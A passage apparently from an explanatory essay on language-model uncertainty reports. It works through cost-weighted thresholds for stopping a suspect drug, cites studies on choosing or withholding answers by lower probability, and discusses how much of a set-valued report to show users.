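Suppose leaving a patient on the drug that caused the rash is four times as bad as stopping a harmless drug. A drug that has probability *p* of being the cause is then worth stopping when 4*p* is more than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 20%. If leaving the patient on the drug that caused the rash is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 10%.

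| Belief state | Stop if four times as bad | Stop if nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning | A | All four |
| Two-way | A and B | A and B |
| Exclusion only | B, C and D | B, C and D |

A report of "A, 0.49" is not enough to make these decisions. The right action also depends on how bad each possible outcome would be, which the doctor may be able to judge better than the model. A model that returns only an action has to rely on its own estimate of this.

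When an action requires a single answer, software can choose it from the report. One cautious option is the answer with the highest lower probability. Yang and colleagues compared several such rules with the answers models gave to ambiguous questions, and this rule matched most often. Software can also use the lower probability to decide whether to answer at all. Manchingal and colleagues tried this on the conversational test with Llama 3.1 8B, using the same stored probabilities under two scoring schemes. When a wrong answer lost half as many points as a right one earned, the system answered 54% of questions and got 93% of those right. When a wrong answer lost four times as many, it answered 16% and got all of them right.

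The objection is stronger when the report goes to a user. In the free-text tests, Qwen2.5 7B's sets contained about six or seven different answers on average, which few people would want to read. A fuller report also doesn't help if the program would do the same thing regardless of its contents. In other cases, a developer can show the user one answer and log the rest. If the user says that answer is wrong, the program can try another from the log without querying the model again.
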